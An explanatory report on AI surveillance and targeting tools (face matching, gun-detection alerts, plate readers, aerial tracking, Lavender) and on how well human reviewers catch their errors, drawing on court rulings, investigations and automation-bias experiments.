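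The trial also tested face matching only in daylight, which lasts about seven and a half hours in Edmonton in December, so it provides little evidence about night shifts. A "critical fault" then stopped the matching for a week, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The police asked for three more weeks, but it is unclear whether they got them.

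The police do not seem to have published any accuracy figures by early December 2026. They were to delete the still images used for matching but keep the original video, so they could rerun the test if they still have the watchlists. They also disagreed with Alberta's privacy commissioner about whether they needed approval. The force's position, quoted in Biometric Update, was that the rules required it to submit a privacy assessment but not to wait for an answer. Western Australia's police started a live facial recognition trial from a marked van in June 2026 without consulting the state's privacy commissioner (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*).

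### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

In the Maryland case, a human check worked. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating crisps. The table combines the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) with the pupils' lawsuit, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

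| Time | Person | Information they had | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's own reviewers (alleged) | The image | Forwarded the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police official | The image | Cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal | The alert and its video, but not the cancellation | Contacted the school's police officer |
| Soon after | The school's police officer | The principal's report and, allegedly, a screenshot | Called the local precinct |
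| 7:23 | The first patrol officer to arrive | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Responded to an armed threat |

The principal had opened a link in a text message and enlarged the picture. Maryland's inspector general for education found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the later text cancelling the alert, The Baltimore Banner reports. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. One remedy would be to show "cancelled" across the picture, so that anyone who opened the alert would see it.

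The police official who helped cancel the alert knew it was false 17 minutes before the first patrol officer arrived. The notification had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The published accounts don't explain why nobody connected it with the precinct's call. By then the call was about a person with a weapon, and the patrol officers may not have known that it began with a software alert. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars came and officers got out with their guns pointed. According to the lawsuit, officers handcuffed and searched four pupils and found nothing.

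The complaint says that the software gave its detection 90% confidence and that more than 99% of the system's alerts in the county were false positives. The Banner reports the inspector general's finding slightly differently, saying that fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. An alert about a police officer's real gun would be correct without needing a call, so the two figures may measure slightly different things. By either figure, a principal who received an alert should have expected it to be harmless.

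The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the boy's hand, and an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the way the packet was lit. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and not race. That doesn't rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark hands against a dark background. Only error rates by group would show whether it does. Those rates would not answer a question Allen's grandfather raised, whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils.

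### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Misidentification from stored images can keep an innocent person in custody much longer than a mistaken stop does. In 2025, a Tennessee woman spent five months in jail after a false face match linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, according to a New York Times report cited by R Street. R Street also cites The Washington Post, which has documented at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States.

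Software used by New York police returned Trevis Williams's photograph among several possible matches for a man who had exposed himself to a woman. The woman then picked Williams out of a photo line-up, and police arrested him in April 2025. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away, according to The New York Times.

Face matching finds people who resemble the suspect, which makes a witness more likely to pick the wrong person from a line-up. The line-up therefore did not independently confirm the match, though it appeared to. Checking Williams's height or location would have given the police evidence that did not depend on his face.

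### The police case for these tools

One argument for drones is speed. A drone flying 3 kilometres in a straight line at 60 kilometres an hour arrives in three minutes, while a patrol car driving 4.5 kilometres by road at an average of 45 kilometres an hour takes six. Seeing the scene before officers arrive can also calm a situation. Police in Chula Vista, California, who began sending drones to calls in 2018, describe a report of a man waving a gun outside a taco shop. The drone's camera showed him using the supposed gun to light a cigarette. Similar video from Kenwood might have helped officers arrive with their guns holstered, if the picture was sharp enough.

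Chula Vista's police department also says it didn't need to send a patrol car for roughly a fifth to a quarter of its drone responses. That could save officers a lot of time, but the department decides which calls to count, and some of them might have ended without a car anyway. The department also chooses which calls get a drone, and bad weather keeps drones on the ground, so comparing drone and car arrival times across all calls would favor drones. A better test would randomly withhold the drone from some suitable calls and compare arrival times, injuries, uses of force and complaints.

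British police made 1,300 arrests using live face matching over two years, according to the Associated Press. The Metropolitan Police's low count of false alerts suggests that a strict threshold can keep mistaken stops rare. The evidence doesn't show how many of the people arrested police would have caught anyway, or what officers could have achieved with the same hours. In Baltimore County, councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent "bad outcomes", but the joint statement doesn't describe any of them.

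## How stored video is used to track people

Software can search stored video by face, clothing, vehicle, time or place, and link the results into a record of where a person went. A shop may have installed a camera to deter burglars, and a police drone may have filmed the same street on its way to a call. If both recordings end up in one search system, an investigator can use them to follow somebody who has no connection with the shop or the call.

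### From recordings to an index

The software does most of the work before anyone searches:

1. A detector finds each person and vehicle in the video.
2. A neural network turns each one into a list of numbers, as in face matching, and may add labels such as "red jacket" or "white van".
3. The software stores the numbers and labels with the time and the camera's location.
4. An investigator types a description or clicks on a person in one frame, and the software returns the most similar entries.

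Suppose 100 cameras record for 30 days and 10,000 people pass each camera every day. Watching all the video would take 72,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. An index with one entry for each time a person passes a camera would have 30 million entries, which a server can compare with a new picture in seconds. The index would take up about 60 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes per entry, while the video might need 130 terabytes. To save money, the owner could delete the video and keep the index. Searches would still work, but nobody could check a match against the video.

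To follow a person from one camera to the next, software compares clothing and build, and uses walking times to rule people out. If the cameras are 600 metres apart, the walk takes about seven minutes. If 20 people a minute pass the second camera and the software considers only those who arrive 5 to 12 minutes after the person left the first, it has 140 candidates. If it wrongly accepts 1% of them, it is left with one or two wrong people as well as the right one. Errors also build up along a route, because after one wrong match the software is following someone else. If each match is right 95% of the time, a track built from ten matches is entirely right only about 60% of the time.

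Vehicles are easier to follow because they carry number plates. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia describes the cameras that the company Flock Safety supplies to Norfolk police. The cameras photograph nearly every passing car, and software reads the plate and records the make, colour and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. Officers can search by partial plate, by description alone, or for every car that passed one camera during a chosen period.

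A search by description finds similar cars, which may not include the right one. In October 2025, a driver in a Dodge Durango killed three people in Florida and fled. Investigators searched Flock's network and found a black Durango nearby, registered to 23-year-old Lindsey Isaacs. According to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), she spent 13 days in jail before a second team noticed that her car had no scratches.

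### A whole city in one picture

Street cameras leave gaps, so a track between two of them is partly a guess. Wide-area cameras on aircraft fill the gaps by recording everything outdoors at once. Digital Trends reports that Ross McNutt, founder of the Ohio company Persistent Surveillance Systems, designed such a system for the military to find out who was planting bombs in Iraq. In January 2016 the company began flying it over Baltimore for the police, funded by a couple in Texas. The public found out in August, and the police stopped the flights after an outcry. They resumed them in May 2020 for a six-month trial, which was announced in advance.

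Each image covered about 32 square miles (83 square kilometres), and the cameras took one every second. In good weather the planes could cover about 90% of the city for some 12 hours a day. These figures come from *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled against the programme. The contract limited the resolution to one pixel per person or vehicle, although the technology was capable of higher resolution. The Pulitzer Center describes a 192-megapixel camera. If its image covers 83 square kilometres, each pixel is about 66 centimetres wide, so a walking person moves about two pixels between images and a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 21.

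The trial produced 6.7 million images, which would take up about 1.3 petabytes at one byte per pixel. Between 15 and 25 analysts worked on them, generally after the fact. When police asked about a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, an analyst went to the images of that time and place, marked the dots at the scene and stepped backwards and forwards through the images, which could show where people had come from and where they fled. Reports could also cover the people they met along the way, and where those people came from and went to.

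### How a dot gets a name

Nobody can recognise a face in one pixel, and RAND (2021), which evaluated the trial, found the images too poor to show a person's characteristics. But an analyst who sees a dot pass a street camera at 2.03 p.m. can look at the person's face in that camera's recording from the same time. The contract provided for linking the aerial images with the city's street cameras, plate readers and gunshot sensors. Analysts can also use homes to identify people. If a dot enters a house in the evening and a dot leaves it the next morning, they are quite possibly the same person, and an address often leads to a name.

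The activists who sued the police cited a study of phone records from about 1.5 million people, in which four random location points were enough to single out 95% of them. That figure probably overstates what the planes could do. Singling out a track does not identify its owner, and phones keep reporting their location at night and indoors, where the planes lost people. But police started with tracks from a crime scene, not random ones, and had their own records to compare them with.

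The police had said the programme couldn't track anyone over several days. An audit by the Policing Project (2020) at New York University, which the court's judgment quotes, found that analysts had watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked her visitors. They had also listed 11 stops that one vehicle made over three days. The police replied that they had meant uninterrupted tracking.

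The auditors also found that images stayed on the servers much longer than the promised 45 days. At first the company kept everything. Later it kept a full day's images whenever police made a request that day and the planes had relevant pictures, which was most days. Pulitzer Center reporters watched one of the planes circle above a march for George Floyd in 2020. If someone was shot across town that afternoon, the company could have kept its images of the march indefinitely.

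### The ruling and the dissent

In June 2021 the full appeals court ruled against the police by eight votes to seven. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had held that obtaining a suspect's phone location history is a search. Chief Judge Roger Gregory applied the same reasoning to the planes. Police could go back and follow anyone in Baltimore because the planes had recorded everyone, so looking at the data was a search and required a warrant. The gaps at night did not change this, since the phone records in *Carpenter* had gaps too.

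Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson argued in dissent that the court shouldn't have decided the case, because the city had ended the programme and deleted about 86% of the images. He also accused the majority of ignoring Baltimore's 335 murders in 2020. He noted that the Supreme Court had allowed police to photograph a back garden from a plane at 1,000 feet, which seems more intrusive than recording people as dots on a public street. The planes lost people who went indoors, and an analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of movement. Wilkinson compared the programme to roadside checks for drunk drivers, which also affect whoever happens to be there.

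Wilkinson's complaint about the evidence is fair, because the majority overruled the trial judge's view of the technology on a record of under 100 pages. The audit suggests that the majority was still right about what the planes could do. Wilkinson's point about labour is less convincing now, because slow, expensive tracking no longer protects people if software can follow the dots.

### Licence plates in court

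Flock's network now has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, and judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search it.

In Norfolk, two residents challenged the city's 176 cameras, which had photographed one resident's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times over four and a half months. In January 2026 the judge ruled for the city because the cameras covered too little of the road network to capture the whole of anyone's movements, though he accepted that such surveillance could become unconstitutional at some point.

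In October Judge Sara Hill of Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion. A sheriff's deputy had searched Flock's database for Melisa Kyle's car, and Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes Hill's finding that all he knew about the car when he searched was that it had a California plate. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. He stopped the car and found 91 pounds of methamphetamine, which Hill excluded from the evidence. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling*, reports that Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court extended privacy protection to phone locations that police obtain from a company such as Google. The Court decided *Chatrie* 6–3 in June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that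 a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the case concerned only a few hours of data, which weakens Wilkinson's argument that short tracks are harmless.

The two judges may have disagreed mainly because the deputy had actually searched for Kyle's car, while Norfolk's police had never looked up either resident. The number of sightings doesn't explain the disagreement. Norfolk keeps its data for 21 days and photographed each resident's plate two or three times a day, so a search for either would have returned roughly 40 to 60 sightings, about as many as the search for Kyle's car. Kyle's sightings covered several states, but the Norfolk sightings would probably have revealed more about daily habits.

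Most courts still side with the police. A federal judge in California did so in September, and *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants* (Frank, 2026) describes a similar ruling in Ohio. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that an Alabama judge rejected Hill's reasoning in November and called each sighting a "snapshot" of a car on a public road. That description is accurate for one photograph, but less so for a month of them in order. The Norfolk case is on appeal to the court that decided the Baltimore case, so that court's ruling could matter more than any of these.

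Legislators and city councils have also restricted plate readers. A Virginia law has barred the state's police from sharing plate data with other states since July 2025, and it led Norfolk to cut storage from 30 days to 21. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) reports that more than 80 US cities have cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse, and mentions numerous cases of officers using the systems to stalk women. Supporters cite studies suggesting that the cameras reduce car theft.

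### Drones over protests

The Baltimore judgment probably allows police to send a drone to one emergency, because the majority distinguished operations against particular targets from a database of everyone's movements. A department that stores video from thousands of flights and makes it searchable comes closer to having such a database.

Video of a protest is sensitive because it shows some of the people who hold a political opinion. The Department of Homeland Security flew drones over the 2020 protests, according to Reason's *Appeals Court Rules Aerial Police Tracking of Citizens Violates Fourth Amendment*. In June 2025 one of its agencies, Customs and Border Protection, acknowledged flying Predator drones over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. It said the drones were there for officers' safety, not to monitor the protests. Even if that was their only purpose, any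 stored video could later be used for another.

### If nobody looks

Defenders of bulk recording sometimes argue that people lose no privacy until a person looks at the data. This has some merit, since a camera that compares each plate with a list of stolen cars and immediately deletes the rest leaves nothing for a curious officer to find. Norfolk's police similarly argued that the two residents had suffered no injury because nobody had searched for them. The judge rejected this argument as it applied to taking and storing photographs and let that part of the challenge proceed, but later ruled for the city on other grounds.

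The argument is much weaker when the data stays searchable, because the cost of following people used to protect them. Having two officers follow a car around the clock for 28 days would take 1,344 hours and cost about $80,000 at $60 an hour, so police would do it only for an important suspect. The Baltimore trial had an initial budget of $3.7 million, or roughly $6 per resident, and a plate search takes minutes. A stored record also lets police trace where someone went last month even if they first suspected that person today, which was previously impossible at any price.

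Because searches take so little effort, officers can also run them for weak reasons. The deputy in Oklahoma entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. In May 2025 officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. That may be true, but the system would have run the same search for an officer who wanted to prosecute her. A log of searches helps only if an independent reviewer reads it and can question entries like "investigation".

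### The European rules

The EU's AI Act distinguishes live identification from searches of stored footage. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, meaning software that recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Member states can allow exceptions by law for:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
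- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

The Act allows police to search stored footage by face but classes the systems that do this as high-risk. Police looking for a particular suspect must request approval within 48 hours. They don't need approval to initially identify a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. This exception seems to cover one of the most common uses, putting a name to a face in a crime-scene video. The Act also prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. These high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed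 delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Clothing and licence plates aren't biometric data, so a system that follows a red jacket or a white van falls largely outside both sets of rules, although data-protection law still applies. Tracking Baltimore's dots would probably fall outside them too. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, one supplier tried to limit such analysis through its contracts. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused, and on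 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law hadn't kept up with the technology. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of a person's life. He also said current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a company shouldn't decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

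The Pentagon and Anthropic were partly talking about different things when they disagreed about surveillance. If "mass surveillance" means only what the law already forbids, Anthropic's clause would have added few restrictions on the Pentagon. The clause matters for analysis that is legal or that courts haven't ruled on, and the licence-plate cases show how unsettled that area is. The Pentagon's objection is also partly reasonable, because a supplier that interprets such a clause broadly could refuse work that elected officials have authorised.

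The courts have ruled on the government's treatment of Anthropic but not on whether such surveillance would be legal. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's decision, finding "ample support" for it. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case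 Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

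## What human reviewers catch and miss

Militaries and police forces mostly respond to worries about this software by promising that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. How much that check helps depends on how often the person notices a mistake. No military seems to have published how often its own reviewers do, so the evidence comes from experiments, many of them with students or paid volunteers, and from investigations of strikes that went wrong.

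### Giving way to a machine that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers chose targets in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Half the photographs carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer said which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the volunteer answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with the volunteer in half of the rounds, whether or not the volunteer was right.

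| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random advice like this is more harmful than it may seem. The students' first answers were right 72% of the time, so a robot that contradicted them at random was wrong in about 72% of the disagreements.

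The volunteers could not check the robot's opinion, because the symbol no longer appeared in the picture. They had to rely on their memory, and they rated their confidence in it at about 55 out of 100. A real reviewer can usually look at the image again. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task does not resemble actual military target identification. Their study also had no group with a human adviser, so the results can't show whether people defer to machines in particular or to any second opinion.

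Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, compared guidance said to come from AI with guidance said to come from people. They asked 295 volunteers to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that was wrong for half of the faces. On average, volunteers gave the same wrong answer as the guidance for 17.9 of those 40 faces when it supposedly came from AI and 16.7 when it supposedly came from people, a difference that could easily be chance. People in an earlier study who had no guidance were right about 67% of the time, so they would have made about 13 mistakes in 40. Wrong guidance therefore added about four mistakes and correct guidance prevented nearly as many, so overall the volunteers did no better than people without help.

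*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft with the wings and tail partly hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from their shape whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, and people seldom change an answer that the advice supports, so participants probably followed the advice in somewhat under half of the disagreements.

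People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in machines. That may be right, but switching is not always a mistake, since half of the advice was correct. In five practice rounds with no time limit, the average participant identified only 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by taking advice that is right half the time.

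### How far volunteers stand in for trained staff

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, a sensible reason to trust it more.

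Military training may explain the gap, but the two groups differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The reported rate at which both groups rejected correct advice, about 45% of trials, is poor evidence of distrust. Based on the trial counts, it seems to include trials in which the person's first answer already matched the advice.

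People can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Cadets aren't experienced analysts, and the best evidence about experienced staff comes from medicine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance on AI was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like those they do at work. Many of the studies that found strong over-reliance used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

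Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to win the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the share for inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. In a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from AI swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. That study had only nine readers, so it is weaker evidence than the mammogram test.

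Experiments with volunteers therefore probably overstate how often a trained analyst would defer to the software on a familiar kind of image. But they also leave out conditions that could make the analyst do worse, such as a commander waiting for an answer or a third night shift in a row. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a military experiment on tiredness, in which people searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when they were alert, and tired people became more confident in their false alarms.

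### Rare errors are easy to miss

A reviewer may also fail to notice something that no machine has pointed out. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature* by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched artificial X-ray pictures of luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. After many bags without a tool, people tend to stop searching sooner and become less willing to say they have found something.

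The effect also occurs in professional work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. According to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of the cancers in normal screening and 12% of the same cancers in that session.

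The difference was even larger in a baggage-search game for phones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In simple searches, people miss some targets because they press the wrong key by accident. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when people could correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder searches, summarised by Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the chance to correct did not solve the problem. A review screen should still have an undo button, since it takes little effort to add.

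Reviewers have to spot the software's mistakes, which become rarer as the software improves. If only one of a detector's recommendations in 100 is wrong, the reviewer will see a long run of correct ones and may well stop looking hard. Suppose the reviewer catches 30% of mistakes when the software is wrong 10% of the time, but only 10% of them when it is wrong 1% of the time. Uncaught mistakes would make up 7% of all recommendations in the first case and 0.9% in the second. The better software is much safer, but the reviewer contributes almost nothing to the improvement.

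### The time available for each target

The average time for a review is simple to calculate:

time per target = number of reviewers × length of the period ÷ number of targets

Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock takes at least 60 people in eight-hour shifts and provides 28,800 minutes of review time a day. If they review 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the number the United States struck on the first day of the war in Iran, they have about 29 minutes for each. At 1,000 targets an hour, they have 72 seconds for each. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, which would allow 23 minutes per target with the same staffing. They also describe 1,000 targets an hour as an American ambition, though the Army's stated goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, not all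 of them strikes.

A person with 29 minutes can open a recent image, compare it with an old one, look the place up on a public map and ask a colleague, but 72 seconds is only enough to glance at two or three pictures. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 professional intelligence analysts took an average of 27 seconds per image to judge only whether it was real or AI-generated. A military would need 250 reviewers on duty to spend 15 minutes on each target at a rate of 1,000 targets an hour.

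Reviewers may also have less time per target than the average when targets arrive in bursts. If half of the day's 1,000 targets arrive within two hours, the 20 reviewers have less than five minutes for each of those. A fast tempo is most dangerous when a target is new or moving, or is an old entry that nobody has checked in advance.

### The 20-second checks reported in Gaza

The best-known report of very short reviews concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage, they said, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. A reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing,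 according to the officers, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said that the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the names were wrong.

Unlike the image-reading systems in this report, Lavender reportedly rated people largely from data other than images, such as phone contacts, chat groups and frequent changes of phone or address. Looking more closely at images would therefore not have exposed most of its mistakes, since a man who belongs to Hamas looks the same from above as one who doesn't. Checking that the target was male could catch the mistake if a fighter had given his phone to his sister, but not if he had given it to his brother.

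The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

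These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can require an examination even if reviewers spend little time on it. Records of how long reviewers had each file open and what they looked at would help settle the matter, but the military does not seem to have published any.

### When a second check adds nothing

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer can disagree with the machine when it is wrong. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors leaves 70, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7%. A second reviewer who uses other information and catches 30% of the remaining errors leaves 49.

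Now suppose the software was wrong because it relied on an outdated record, and the reviewer checks its answer against the same record. The answer will match every time, so the reviewer may catch almost none of the 100 errors, and a third or fourth person who opens the same file will do no better. The repeated reviews of the school's entry at Minab seem to have failed in roughly this way.

How independent a second reviewer's check is depends partly on how visible the object is. The experiments in *Errors in visual search* suggest that when an object is clearly visible, misses are almost entirely random, so a second look has a good chance of finding it. When objects are faint, people more often miss the same ones repeatedly. A person half hidden under a tree in a drone video is similarly hard to see, so a picture from another angle would probably help more than a second reviewer.

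Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct ones, the commander loses 45 real targets while avoiding 30 mistaken ones. People tend to complain about lost targets but may never learn that a rejected target was a school, so reviewers may come under pressure to approve more.

### People watching video themselves

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American Predator drone began following three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The crew controlled the drone from Nevada, while analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw. According to a transcript that the Los Angeles Times obtained, the analysts reported possible children. The crew doubted it, and later messages used the word "adolescents" instead. After more than three hours, helicopters fired on the convoy, which was carrying civilians, and killed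 between 15 and 23 of them, depending on the count. The Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the drone crew and also faulted the command posts that should have questioned it.

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing another attack and took the containers he was loading for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. A missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before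 the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

In both cases, people had hours of original video and no detector labelling it. The crews had plenty of time but spent it confirming a mistaken idea, so twenty-nine minutes per target would not have been enough by itself. Software that labelled a small figure "child" might have helped in Kabul, but in Uruzgan human analysts had already reported children, and the crew argued them out of it.

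These two cases can't show whether people make more mistakes than software. Investigators study strikes that killed civilians, and much less is public about times when a crew noticed a child and held its fire.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice. This is sensible, because a reviewer who has already seen the label "missile launcher" may look only for features that fit it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which researchers secretly shuffled a computer's ranking of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

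But hiding the advice at first is not enough. The volunteers in Holbrook's experiments, and in Horowitz and Kahn's, all committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and many still changed it. People can also read an image correctly and then make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors who had classified a breast image correctly changed the patient's treatment plan to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of such cases. A better design would save the first answer and send every disagreement to someone who doesn't know which answer came from the machine.

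There is little direct experimental evidence that showing reviewers the original image and its date helps, but they can't notice a new wall in an image they can't see. The image should probably open automatically, because people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, in an experiment with 2,784 participants described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For a building, the screen should show the newest image next to the one someone used to label it, with both dates.

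There is better evidence for planted test cases. Airport screeners in many countries already see fictitious weapons in some X-ray images, followed by an explanation. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of pictures. They added 50 pictures with a known T to every 250 real ones and gave immediate feedback on the added pictures, which helped the students find more of the real Ts. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the planted pictures mainly helped people find the kind they resembled. So planted pictures of tanks would probably do little to help a reviewer notice a school with an old military label.

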